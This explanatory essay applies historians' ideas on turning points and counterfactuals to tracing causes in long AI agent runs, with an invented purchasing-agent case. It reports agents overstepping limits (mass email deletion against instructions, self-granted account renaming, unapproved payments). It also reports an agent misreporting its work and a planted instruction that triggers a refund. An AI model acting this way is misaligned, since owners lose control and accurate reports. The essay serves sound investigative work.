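# Finding the turning points in a long AI agent run

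## What a long agent run is and why its causes are disputed

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model chooses, such as searching a website, editing a file, sending an email or paying a bill. Agents now work for hours or days, often with nobody watching. Sometimes an agent does something its owner never wanted, and no single message in the record explains it. The owner then needs to know which earlier interactions produced the behaviour, and who or what should bear responsibility for it. People who study agents disagree about how to answer even the first question, partly because of the way agents work and partly because, as historians have long found, it is hard to establish what caused an event that happened only once.

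### How an agent works for days

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, has to supply the relevant past every time as text: the instructions, the messages so far, the results of earlier actions. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes the whole thing as a sequence:

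s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y

Here aₖ is the action the model chooses at step k, oₖ is the result the tool returns, and y is a score between 0 and 1 for the outcome. The state sₖ is the exact text from which the model chooses aₖ, and s₀ is the starting state. The choice involves chance, so the model may act differently when given the same text twice.

The harness may call the model thousands of times, as Osmani (2026) explains in *Long-running Agents*, a guide for engineers. The text soon outgrows the model's context window, the limit on how much it can read at once. A day of continuous work overflows even a window of a million tokens (word fragments). One remedy is compaction, in which a language model summarizes the text as it nears the limit and the harness replaces the original with the much shorter summary. Another is saved memory, in which the agent writes notes, plans and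 progress files to disk and reads them back in later sessions. Many harnesses also log every action and result, so an investigator with the log can see far more of the past than the agent could when it acted.

A *run* is everything one agent does and receives between its start and the moment under study, even if that takes several days. An *interaction* is one exchange or event in the run: a message, a tool call with its result, a note saved to memory, or a compaction.

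One large example is the rewrite of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, supervising Anthropic's model Claude, moved all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work used about 50 scripted workflows and up to 64 copies of Claude at once, produced 6,502 saved sets of changes, and cost around $165,000 at list prices. Each copy of Claude had its own context, so this was technically many runs, but shared files connected them. Before any Rust code existed, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should carry over to Rust. Claude wrote up the discussion in a file called PORTING.md, which the copies that translated the code had to follow. A remark from that first conversation could therefore shape code written days later by a copy that had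 never seen the conversation.

### What the agent sees and what it has changed

The past affects an agent through its *history*, which is the part of the past that the agent can see when it decides, and through the state of the world it has acted on. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) draw this distinction in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. For example, if an agent deletes a file on Monday and a compaction on Tuesday leaves out any mention of it, the deletion is no longer in the history, but the file is still missing. A memory note on disk is part of the world, and it joins the history once the harness loads it. The paper also singles out a third item, the internal state of the running software, such as the position of a random-number generator, which matters mainly when someone tries to restore a run exactly.

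In *CHAINSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) measured the two routes separately. They gave coding agents 100 chains of related bugs, mostly three to a chain, and compared three conditions. In the first, every bug began from files that already contained the correct fixes for the earlier ones. In the second, the agent started a fresh conversation with the files its own earlier attempts had left. The third condition kept both those files and the old conversation. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing context, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in the first condition, 36.5% in the second and 36.9% in the third. So the earlier mistakes did their harm through the files, and keeping the conversation made little difference on average, though one model, GPT-5.5, gained about five points from it. Under the simplest setup, 48% of the failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same model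 fixed when it started from correct files. That figure is rough, because a model's output varies between attempts and some bugs would have come out differently on any second try.

Undoing changes to an agent's environment does not undo changes to its context, or vice versa. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring the environments agents work in, can roll files and services back to an earlier point but leaves the agent's context as it was, so the agent can still see its failed attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.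 Restoring the agent's memory to the moment before the renaming would leave the account with the wrong name.

### Why the last step is often the wrong place to look

An agent's failure can be settled before the step that does the harm, even though that step is the obvious one to blame. Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call issues the refund, but the outcome was settled before the agent made the call.

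In that example the decision comes one step before the act, but in long runs the gap can be much wider. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues had people read 1,140 failed runs and mark the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. That error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and more than 100 steps before it in 28.4% of the runs. In 95 failed runs by teams of agents, Wang, Wen and colleagues found that the fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. Both results depend on how someone read the record (people in the first study, Claude in the second), and readers often disagree. Pairs of annotators in the first study chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

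Some of that disagreement may be about what "the cause" means. *Failure as a Process* (2026) marks three moments in a failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovers, and the first visible sign of trouble. In one of its examples, the error comes at step 4, but a check exposes it only at step 14. Two readers could name different steps in that run and both be right. Errors also cluster. In software tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 40.4% of steps immediately after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps after a correct one. Part of that difference may reflect hard stretches of work, where any step is likely to fail, but it does mean that the last mistake in a run usually comes after others.

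One way an early interaction can affect a run much later is through a summary, mostly because of what the summary leaves out. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. It deleted hundreds of emails, and Yue had to intervene physically to stop it, according to the OECD's incident database entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). In a blog post, Simon Willison quotes Yue's explanation that the inbox was so large that it triggered a compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

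Yue's account is one person's explanation of one run. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of instruction in 100 sessions. In each, the researchers gave an agent an inbox and the instruction, let a compaction happen, and then told the agent to continue without authorising any deletion. No session contained a deletion before the compaction, but 30 did afterwards. The the summary had dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. This is good evidence for Yue's account, because deletions were much more likely when the instruction was lost, although the agent still deleted nothing in 47 of those 75 sessions.

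Saved notes can also add something nobody said. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a user who says "go ahead, no need to check with me" during a routine clean-up. The user means only the clean-up, but the agent saves a general note not to ask for confirmation. In a later session, it sends a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Notes can also be wrong without a careless remark from the user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the memories of two agents and found that 86–100% of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged were recorded as confirmed facts.

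A mistake can also sit unnoticed in a changed file. During the Bun port, Claude needed a number for the size of a storage block and wrote in 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value, but none did. The original figure was 2,048, so the new version could hold about 270,000 file names where the old one held 8.4 million. Bun's whole test suite passed, and the fault surfaced only when real projects exceeded the lower limit and crashed. Someone who looked only at the crash would have seen a program correctly refusing to write past the end of a list, not the placeholder that caused the problem. Sumner reports the fault in a list of 19 known regressions, all since fixed.

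### Turning points in a past that happens once

Historians have long argued about how to pick the decisive moments out of a chain of events. The essay *Turning points* defines a turning point as an event or choice that profoundly changes the direction of what follows. The event has to be *contingent*, meaning that things might well have gone on as before, and its effect has to last, so that going back becomes difficult. The New Deal is perhaps an example. When Nguyen Van Thieu took office in South Vietnam in 1967, people announced a new era, but the old policies continued, so it was not a turning point. *Turning points* also argues that nobody can recognise a turning point while it is happening, because only later events show whether the change lasted.

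Every such judgement contains a claim about something that never happened. To call the New Deal a turning point is to say that American politics would have taken a different course without it. Philosophers call such a claim a *counterfactual* and its "had this been different" part the *antecedent*. Nobody can observe a United States without the New Deal, so historians have to argue from mechanisms, comparable cases and archival evidence.

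There may also be no turning point to find, so it would be a mistake to assume in advance that one interaction must stand out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of History* raises the possibility that some very large events have causes that are "small, granular, gradual, and cumulative". The best available explanation of Rome's fall might then be many minor processes. Agents can go wrong in the same way. Osmani describes how successive summaries wear away the original goal over many context windows, and how an agent can pick up a shortcut from a few unusual interactions and begin applying it everywhere.

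Unlike a historian, an investigator who has saved enough of an agent's run can restore the agent and its files at an earlier point, change one thing and let the model continue, as many times as the budget allows. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that claims about what in an agent's history made it act should rest on such evidence, because no one can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the action or merely happened alongside it. Investigators can then test whether an interaction was a turning point, meaning that it was contingent and that it markedly and lastingly changed the chances of the later behaviour. How large a change counts as marked is left to measurement.

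A re-run can restore the model, its history and a copy of its files to their state on Tuesday, but it can't restore the customer who answered an email that day or the market in which the agent placed an order. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. A re-run therefore tests the agent with stand-ins for the people and systems it dealt with, and how much it reveals about the original events depends on how good the stand-ins are.

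### An invented example

The following case is invented. A business owner sets up an agent to do the purchasing, and over six days five things happen.

| Day | Label | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | The owner tells the agent to ask before spending over $500. |
| 2 | B | The owner tells it to stop asking about every little thing. |
| 3 | C | The agent pays $620 without asking, and the owner thanks it. |
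| 4 | D | A compaction drops the $500 limit from the agent's context. |
| 6 | E | A supplier sends an urgent demand, and the agent pays $4,000 without asking. |

The owner reads the log and blames D, arguing that the agent would have asked if the summary had kept the limit. The company that sold the agent replies that the agent had already broken the limit on day 3, with the instruction still in its context, and been thanked for it. On this view, B or C caused the damage, and the compaction only removed a rule that the agent had stopped following. Someone else might blame the supplier, since there would have been no $4,000 to pay without the demand on day 6. Each of them is making a counterfactual claim, and more than one of these claims could be true.

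The investigator can't settle the dispute from the log alone. The log still contains the $500 limit, which makes the payment look like plain disobedience, but by day 6 the limit was no longer in the agent's history. The investigator can restore the agent to day 4, give it a summary that keeps the limit, deliver the supplier's demand word for word, and see what it does. If it pays, that is evidence against the owner's theory. If it asks the supplier for more time, someone has to decide how the supplier would have replied, because there is no saved copy of the supplier to restore.

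## Stating what needs explaining and listing the candidates

The owner, the seller and whoever blames the supplier may disagree partly because they are explaining different things. "Why did the agent pay without asking, rather than ask?" is a question about the $500 limit and how the agent came to ignore it. "Why did it pay $4,000 rather than $400?" is mostly a question about the supplier, who demanded the money. Each question has a *contrast*, the alternative that follows "rather than", and a different contrast can lead to a different turning point. (A $400 payment would have been within the limit, so nobody would be investigating it.)

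### Fixing the outcome and its contrast

This step is necessary because infinitely many factors go into any event, and the event in its full detail needed every one of them. The German sociologist Max Weber made this point early in the twentieth century, in an essay reprinted in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*. Explaining the payment exactly as it happened, down to the second and the wording of the transfer, would mean listing nearly everything in the run. The list gets shorter only when the investigator decides which features of the event matter. In Weber's example, the death of Caesar, a judge would want to know whether the stabbing and the killer's state of mind meet the legal definition of a crime, and a doctor might care how the wound killed him. A historian cares about neither and asks how the death affected Roman politics.

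In Weber's view, the choice of what to explain depends on the inquirer's interests, but what caused it is a question of fact. The owner and the seller can choose different outcomes to explain, but they still have to accept the same answer about what caused each one.

It also matters whether the question is why something happened at all or why it happened when it did. In March 1848, two shots set off street fighting in Berlin. The historian Eduard Meyer thought it didn't matter who had fired them, because any accident would have started the fighting. Weber accepts this for the sake of argument, but adds that the shots may have helped determine when the fighting began, and that a later outbreak might have gone differently. The supplier's demand in the invented case could have played a similar role. If the agent had already stopped asking about anything by day 4, the next large bill would have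 led to an unapproved payment anyway, and the demand explains only why the payment came on day 6.

People also describe earlier events in terms of the outcome, often without noticing. The philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything as it happens and writes it all down. *What did Danto show?* explains that even this chronicler could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years War was beginning, because nobody could yet know how long the war would last. Danto used the term *narrative sentences* for statements like this, which describe one event by referring to a later one. The philosopher Paul Roth says more generally that some statements that are true of a given time can't be known, or even made, at that time.

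A complete log of a run is about as close as possible to an Ideal Chronicle. Its day 2 entries can include the owner's remark about not asking over every little thing, but not that the remark led to the $4,000 payment, if it did, because the payment hadn't happened yet. So a turning point is always relative to a stated outcome. García-Montoya and Mahoney's *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* accordingly defines a critical event as a contingent event that was causally important for a particular outcome in a particular case.

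Hindsight also makes every lapse before day 6 look like a step towards the payment, although the same log may hold a dozen lapses that had no consequences. It is safer to write down the outcome before reading the log closely.

The first visible sign of a behaviour is particularly easy to mistake for its cause. In the invented case, the first sign is the $620 payment on day 3. If the owner's remark on day 2 had already changed how the agent treated the limit, the payment was only a result of that change, and blocking it would have made little difference to day 6. But the payment may also have been a cause, because the agent may later have treated it as a precedent for spending without approval. To find out whether it was, the investigator has to alter the payment while leaving the remark unchanged.

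Finally, the investigator must be able to score the outcome in runs that haven't happened yet. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) reports an experiment that failed this requirement. The researchers trained controllers to decide when a customer-service agent should act and when it should step back. To get training labels, they forked each conversation, forced one action and let the conversation continue for a fixed number of turns. But the benchmark's evaluator scores a conversation only if the agent or the user ends it, and the researchers had cut their branches short. The controllers then chose to abstain and hand over at all 6,771 decisions. The researchers concluded that the cut-offs caused this pattern and that it was not evidence of whether the controllers could choose well.

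For the purchasing agent, a workable outcome might be paying more than $500 within a day of the supplier's demand without first asking the owner. A re-run in which it pays $3,800 would count. Before seeing any results, the investigator should also decide how to score a re-run in which the agent has neither paid nor asked because it is still haggling with the supplier.

### Dividing the run into interactions

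García-Montoya and Mahoney require an event to have a crisp beginning and end before anyone treats it as a cause. The question "what would have happened without X?" has no clear meaning until someone says where X starts and stops.

Researchers divide logs into steps differently, even though a log already comes in separate entries. *Divergent Paths* (2026) counts each turn by the agent as one step, so a message and the tool calls sent with it count together. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent's reasoning, its action and the result into a single step. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats every action and every observation as a separate component, so a tool call and its result are two components.

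Historians have the same trouble deciding when the taking of the Bastille began and ended. The crowd stormed the fortress on 14 July 1789, but for the American historian William Sewell the event lasted from 12 to 23 July, as Mathieu (2020) explains in *Is Historical Temporality “Heterogeneous” and “Contingent”?* It began when Parisians reacted to the king's dismissal of a minister and ended when the National Assembly sanctioned the storming, which made it a legitimate act of the sovereign people. The limits of the event therefore depended partly on what politicians did after the fighting. Sewell accepted that the exact limits are ultimately arbitrary.

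The owner's thanks on day 3 may have worked rather like the Assembly's decision. The $620 payment had broken the rule, but after the thanks it began to look like something the owner had allowed.

The table lists C as one event, but it consists of two interactions, the payment and the thanks. Suppose an investigator replaces both, and the agent then asks on day 6. It would be correct to conclude that C was the turning point, but not very useful, because the owner still wouldn't know whether to block small unapproved payments or to stop thanking the agent for them. Testing the two separately might show that one matters much more, or that neither has any effect without the other.

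Merging events can also bias an argument. If the seller persuades everyone to treat days 2 and 3 as a single event, "the owner relaxed the rule", then B and C are no longer rivals, and the seller's theory looks stronger simply because it includes more. Splitting an event can make a cause look weaker than it is. If the supplier had spread its demand over thirty short messages, removing any one of them might have changed nothing, and an investigator who tested them one by one could have wrongly cleared the supplier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about scale in history, that a study of a few villages during the Chinese Revolution can be expected to produce different findings from a study of the whole revolution.

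A sensible default is to start with the smallest units in the log, merge them only for a stated reason, and check whether dividing the log differently changes the answer.

Sewell also required that people at the time recognise an event as notable. A reviewer objected that car-making settled in Detroit and film-making in Hollywood without attracting that kind of attention, even though both developments had large effects. The reviewer is surely right about agents, at least, because hardly anyone notices a compaction when it happens.

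### Examining the record

Historical archives are incomplete and contradictory, sometimes on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Franco's efforts to conceal the mass killing of Republicans after the Spanish Civil War. An agent's log is usually a far better record than that, but it can still lack things the investigator needs:

- **The exact text the model received before each decision.** Once a compaction has replaced some of the messages, a log of all messages no longer supplies this.
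- **Old versions of saved notes.** Agents overwrite their notes, so the file on disk on day 6 may differ from the one the agent read on day 4.
- **Full tool results.** Rafi and colleagues check suspicious steps against complete tool outputs where those exist, and otherwise have to rely on summaries.
- **Changes made by other people.** If a colleague edits a shared spreadsheet, the agent's log has no sign of it until the agent next opens the file.
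- **The versions of the model and the harness.** An update in the middle of the week can change behaviour without any interaction having caused it.

If something that mattered could plausibly have happened in a gap, the gap belongs on the list of candidates.

The owner will probably start by asking the agent why it paid. The answer is testimony, and an example from Weber shows how to weigh it. A tired mother hits her child and her husband objects. She replies that she had just quarrelled with the cook, that she would not have done it otherwise, and that he knows she isn't usually like that. Weber observes that she is reasoning as a historian would, by making a counterfactual claim and supporting it with a general rule about how she normally behaves. She has more evidence than her husband because she remembers her own state of mind, but Weber regards this as a difference of degree. Memory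 can be inaccurate, and people who honestly want to explain themselves often can't. Her husband could check her explanation by looking at how she treats the child on days when she hasn't quarrelled with the cook.

An agent's explanation is often less reliable than the mother's, because the agent can draw only on the text still in its context. If the owner of the invented purchasing agent asks on day 7 why it ignored the $500 limit, the model will be working from a summary that doesn't mention the limit, but it may well produce a plausible reason anyway.

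Qian and colleagues describe a case in which an agent gave a false explanation of its own work. A user asked the agent to find a particular report and write a training manual from its findings. The searches failed, but the agent said it had found "alternative sources" and wrote the manual anyway. The researchers measured which earlier text had made the manual likely and found that it was the user's request, which had described the report in detail. In another case, the agent said it was relying on a past experience, and the measurements supported this. These two runs come from a set of eight that the researchers constructed, so they don't show how often agents explain themselves correctly. An attentive reader of the log would also have doubted the agent's claim about the manual without the measurements, since no search had succeeded.

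Testimony is still worth collecting because it is often specific enough to test. If the agent says it paid because the supplier threatened to cancel an order, the investigator can list the threat as a candidate and later re-run day 6 without it.

### Shortening the list

A six-day run may contain thousands of interactions, and re-running the agent many times from each would cost far more than the $4,000. Researchers have tried several ways to pick the few worth testing.

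Rafi and colleagues trace errors back through the dependencies between steps. Their target is the smallest set of steps whose correction would have turned the wrong final answer into the right one:

minimise |S| subject to f(τ with the steps in S corrected) = o*

Here τ is the run, S is a set of steps, o* is the right answer, and f gives the final answer once the later steps have adapted to the correction.

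A language model searches for the turning point. It first describes how the task should go, using the instructions, the tools and the wrong answer. It does not see the agent's intermediate work at this stage, because everything after an early mistake can look reasonable. The model then summarises the run in short windows, marks suspicious steps and labels the links between them. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, be unrelated to it or introduce a new error, and some steps produce results that no later step uses. The model drops a mistake from the list if a later step corrected it or if its result went unused. If a step merely built on an earlier mistake, the earlier mistake becomes the candidate instead. The model ranks the remaining candidates, assesses whether correcting each of the top three would have made the run succeed, and compares its choice with the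 two steps on either side.

The test used Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents in which people had marked the decisive error. With its best models, FALAT chose the marked step in 46.0% of the runs by automatically assembled teams and 29.1% of those by hand-built teams. The best figures for CHIEF, an earlier method, were 37.3% and 17.0%. Runs in the first group had at most ten steps, so that result is weak evidence about work lasting days. In the second group, FALAT came within five steps of the mark 43–53% of the time, depending on the model. The layered summaries seem to help most. Without them, accuracy with the model GPT-5.4-Mini fell from 42.0% to 31.7% in the first group and from 22.2% to 17.2% in the second. Removing the labels on the links lowered accuracy by 4.7 and 3.4 points, but the second group had only 58 runs, so 3.4 points is about two runs.

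FALAT has some weaknesses that matter for the purchasing agent. It relies on a language model's estimate of whether a correction would have rescued the run, without re-running anything to check. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that the short windows can miss links between distant steps, and the purchasing agent's run has such a link, between a remark on day 2 and a payment on day 6. They also count a step as decisive only if it involves an independent decision, and a compaction could easily look like a step that just passes on earlier information.

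Qian and colleagues rely on the model's probabilities instead of its opinions, and their method applies to any action, including successful ones. They show the model the run one component at a time and calculate how likely it would be, at each point, to produce the action it eventually took:

ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

Here a is the action, Cᵢ is the i-th component, and gᵢ is the gain from adding it. A second stage then scores each sentence in the components with the largest gains. A sentence scores highly if removing it makes the action much less likely and the action remains fairly likely when the model receives that sentence alone.

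In one of their eight runs, a financial adviser instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user described buying an expensive laptop against the adviser's advice. The top-scoring sentence in that message was about the laptop helping the user earn $800. In 94% of tests across the eight runs, the top-scoring sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked, compared with 81% for two established scoring methods. This is encouraging, but it measures agreement with people's guesses about what drove the model, in runs that the researchers had mostly designed themselves.

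The gains are differences between logarithms, so a component that raises the probability of an action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 gets a slightly larger gain (4.6) than one that raises it from 1 in 100 to 90 in 100 (4.5). The second, however, is far more likely to be the turning point.

A bigger problem is that the method scores the exact action, including the amount and the payee. In the invented case, both appear in the supplier's demand, so the demand would probably get the largest gain regardless of what made the agent stop asking. That would help explain why the agent paid $4,000, but the owner wants to know why it paid without asking. Qian and colleagues note that other scores could replace the likelihood. The investigator could write two short continuations, one in which the agent pays and one in which it asks, and track how the balance between them shifts. A compaction removes text,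 so the investigator would have to score the decision once with the original text and once with the summary.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to look first at steps that change the environment, such as issuing a refund or cancelling a booking. It compares customer-service runs by three models with correct runs of the same tasks and counts the extra or missing environment-changing steps in each. Each additional mismatch was associated with 87–96% lower odds of success on airline tasks and 55–92% lower odds on retail tasks. For steps that only gathered information, each mismatch was associated with 1–19% lower odds. Environment-changing steps made up only 14–18% of the total, so starting with them shortens the initial list of candidates by more than four-fifths.

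Part of this result follows from how the benchmark scores runs. According to *Divergent Paths*, the benchmark's successor counts a run as successful if the database ends up in the right state and the agent has told the user what it needed to. The original works in much the same way. A run with one refund too many will almost always fail such a test, whatever led to the refund. Cuadron and colleagues also built a safeguard that asks the user to confirm these steps, repeats the key instructions beforehand and trims old context. It raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate by a relative 28% on airline tasks and 11% on retail tasks, but because the three changes were made together, it is hard to say how much the confirmations contributed.

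In the invented case, the two payments are the steps that changed the environment. An investigator who looked only at these would miss the owner's remark and the compaction. Such steps are more useful as starting points, because the investigator can work backwards from each payment through the messages, notes and summaries that the agent had in its context when it paid.

Since these methods miss different things, it makes sense to test every interaction that any of them picks out. Including one that turns out not to matter means some extra re-runs, but nobody will test one that is left off the list. For the purchasing agent, the list would contain the owner's remark, the $620 payment, the thanks, the compaction and the supplier's demand, plus a few interactions chosen at random. If altering the random ones changes the outcome about as often as altering the others, either the shortlist was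 poor or the behaviour built up from many small influences.

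## Choosing what to change in the past

To find out whether the owner's remark on day 2 led to the $4,000 payment in the invented case, an investigator would re-run the week with the remark removed or changed. The investigator could delete the message, reword it so that the owner tells the agent to stop asking about purchases under $50, have a colleague send the same words, or replace it with an equally long message about office hours. The agent might ask before paying in some of these re-runs and pay straight away in others, because each re-run tests the effect of a different change.

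*On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2024) gives a historical example of the same ambiguity. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight and confirmed Einstein's prediction. Eddington was a Quaker, and he hoped the work would bring British and German scientists together again after the war. If he hadn't been a Quaker, the chance of anyone making the measurement that year may depend on whether he had some other religion instead or had lost his faith in humanity. Virmajoki advises never asking what would have happened if an event had simply not occurred, and always saying what happened in its place.

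Deleting a message doesn't avoid this problem. If the agent answered the owner's remark with "Understood, I'll use my judgement", that reply stays in the history after the remark is deleted, even though it no longer responds to anything. The investigator has to decide whether to delete the reply too, and then whether to delete whatever the agent did because of it.

### Four rules for changing history

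Philosophers and historians have proposed several rules for which changes to the past are acceptable. The philosopher David Lewis would leave the past exactly as it was until just before the event, then make the smallest change that brings about the alternative. He called this change a miracle because nothing earlier leads up to it.

Lewis illustrated what the rule excludes with an example from Peter Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. The second line of reasoning *backtracks*, meaning it changes earlier events so that the supposed event comes about naturally. Lewis thought people reason this way only in special contexts.

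Under Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin's minimal-rewrite rule, which sounds similar but works differently, historians consider only changes that could plausibly have happened, given what we know about the actual past. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reason this way about the Cuban missile crisis. They reject the premise of some people's argument that Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had shown more resolve beforehand. Kennedy had no motive for issuing a warning, because he had no reason to suspect that missiles were coming and elections were still months away. To give him a motive, a historian would have to move the elections or change what he could have known.

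Niall Ferguson would apply an even stricter rule, admitting only the alternatives that evidence from the time shows people considered. A historian can check this against documents, but Virmajoki objects that what people considered is a poor guide to what was possible. For example, few people at the end of the nineteenth century expected the fundamental changes in physics that followed.

The philosopher James Woodward proposes a *surgical intervention*, which changes one thing and affects the outcome only through that thing. Barometers show why the second condition matters. A storm is likely to follow when a barometer reading drops because the air pressure has dropped, but not when it drops because somebody has pushed the needle. Only pushing the needle tests whether barometers cause storms. Virmajoki points out that this is true even in an abandoned house, where a drop in pressure is much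 more likely than somebody pushing the needle.

### Replacing Chamberlain

Historians mostly don't follow Lewis or Woodward. In *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, Reiss (2009) reports that virtually all the historical counterfactuals he has examined backtrack. One of his examples is Yuen Foong Khong's study of what would have happened if Britain had stood firm in the Munich crisis of 1938 instead of letting Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia.

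Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain was too sure of appeasement for Khong to imagine him changing his mind. So Khong replaces him with Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper or Winston Churchill, who all wanted a harder line and could conceivably have been in charge. He then considers three possible outcomes: Hitler backs down, his opponents in Germany overthrow him, or war comes a year early. Khong argues that even the early war would have been no worse than the one that began in 1939.

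The trouble is that a different prime minister changes more than the diplomacy. Chamberlain justified appeasement partly by saying that Britain was not well enough armed to fight, and the slow pace of rearmament was partly his own doing. Under Churchill, Britain would probably have had stronger forces by 1938, and these could have affected the war whatever he said at Munich. The choice of prime minister therefore reaches the outcome by two routes:

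prime minister → policy at Munich → war

prime minister → rearmament → war

Khong could be right that history would have gone better under Churchill even if standing firm at Munich would have achieved nothing. Reiss points out more generally that when one event causes two others, removing it removes both, which can make one of the two look like the cause of the other.

Even so, Reiss doesn't think historians are making a mistake. They often want to know how much a person mattered, or whether a policy would have worked, and for that they only need to know what would have made a difference. If Britain could have taken a firm line only by rearming first, a government choosing between the two policies would not have needed to know whether the weapons or the diplomacy would deter Hitler.

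Virmajoki argues that the plausibility test replaces one question with another. The historian starts with "had C been the case" but answers "had D been the case", where D is the most plausible set of circumstances that includes C. A question about standing firm at Munich, for example, becomes a question about a Churchill government. In a classic study, the economic historian Robert Fogel modelled the American economy without railroads and concluded that little would have been different. Richard Evans, a critic of counterfactual history, says that this was not counterfactual history, because Fogel never suggested that the railroads might not have been built. Virmajoki thinks this doesn't matter, because Fogel wanted to know what the railroads contributed and could find out by assuming they were missing.

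Virmajoki seems right about questions of cause, but plausibility matters for contingency, as he accepts. To show that an event was a turning point, an investigator therefore needs both a surgical change to test the event's effect and a plausible alternative to show that it could have gone differently.

Khong's kind of counterfactual suits someone deciding what to do next time. In the invented case, the owner may be considering a switch to a product that writes better summaries. Imagining that the agent had used that product changes every summary of the week, and perhaps the agent's other habits too. That comparison is sensible for a buyer, but it can't show whether the compaction on day 4 caused the payment. Ferguson's rule is probably most useful for judging decisions, since it is hard to blame people for missing an option that had not occurred to anyone. For an agent, the closest equivalent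 to the options people had thought of would be those that appear in its instructions or written reasoning.

### Four ways to edit an agent's history

An investigator with a saved run can come close to performing Lewis's miracle by editing only the agent's history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four kinds of edit. Each leaves the files, accounts and running software as they were, provided the restored copy matches the original, and the investigator compares the edited version with an unedited one.

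| Edit | What the investigator does | Example from the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired history | Corrects an error in the record | The history shows the agent asking before it spent $620 |
| Changed source | Keeps the words but attributes them to someone else | "Stop asking about every little thing" comes from a colleague |
| Length-matched placebo | Substitutes harmless or idealized content of the same length | The owner's remark becomes a message about office hours |
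| Injected event | Inserts something that did not happen | The history contains a second unapproved payment |

The placebo is useful because deletion also shortens the history, which may change an agent's behaviour whatever was removed. An investigator who deletes a long exchange therefore can't tell whether the content or the length made the difference.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used histories of equal length to separate the effect of a history's content from the effect of its length. Copies of the same model played games of up to 500 rounds in which each player gains in the short run by not cooperating, but both do better over time if they cooperate. In many cases, the models cooperated less when they could see more of the past. In the Trust Game, the researchers kept the visible history at 80 rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented records in which both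 players cooperated. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative, averaged over three runs.

| Model | All 80 rounds real | Latest 40 real | Latest 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 31.6 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 11.6 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 10.6 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 28.5 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 13.5 | 36.3 |

Since the number of rounds never changed, length alone can't explain the recovery. The experiment's implications for any particular past event are less clear. The researchers rebuilt the false record before every round, and both players saw it, so they tested what happens when the players always see a nearly spotless past. That differs from removing the early betrayals, which would have given the players a clean record at the start that they might still have spoiled later.

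The invented rounds also made two changes at once, removing betrayals and adding cooperation. A variant in another game, the Traveler's Dilemma, helps to separate these effects by including both mutual betrayals and mutual cooperation in the invented rounds, in proportions based on the original record. With two real rounds left, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time when the invented rounds were all cooperative, but 3.1% when they were mixed. Mistral-7B fell from 52.4% to 28.8%. Gemma-3-12B barely changed, at 99.0% and 94.5%, and the two Llama models almost always cooperated in both conditions. Reminders of betrayal clearly affected some models, but a third condition with neutral filler would have been useful.

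The same distinction matters for the owner's thanks on day 3. Replacing the thanks with a message about office hours tests whether the agent needed encouragement to make the later payment. Replacing it with "please ask next time" tests whether a correction would have stopped the payment. If the agent pays after the office hours message but asks after the correction, it didn't need the thanks to go wrong, but the owner missed a chance to prevent the payment.

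### The same words from a different source

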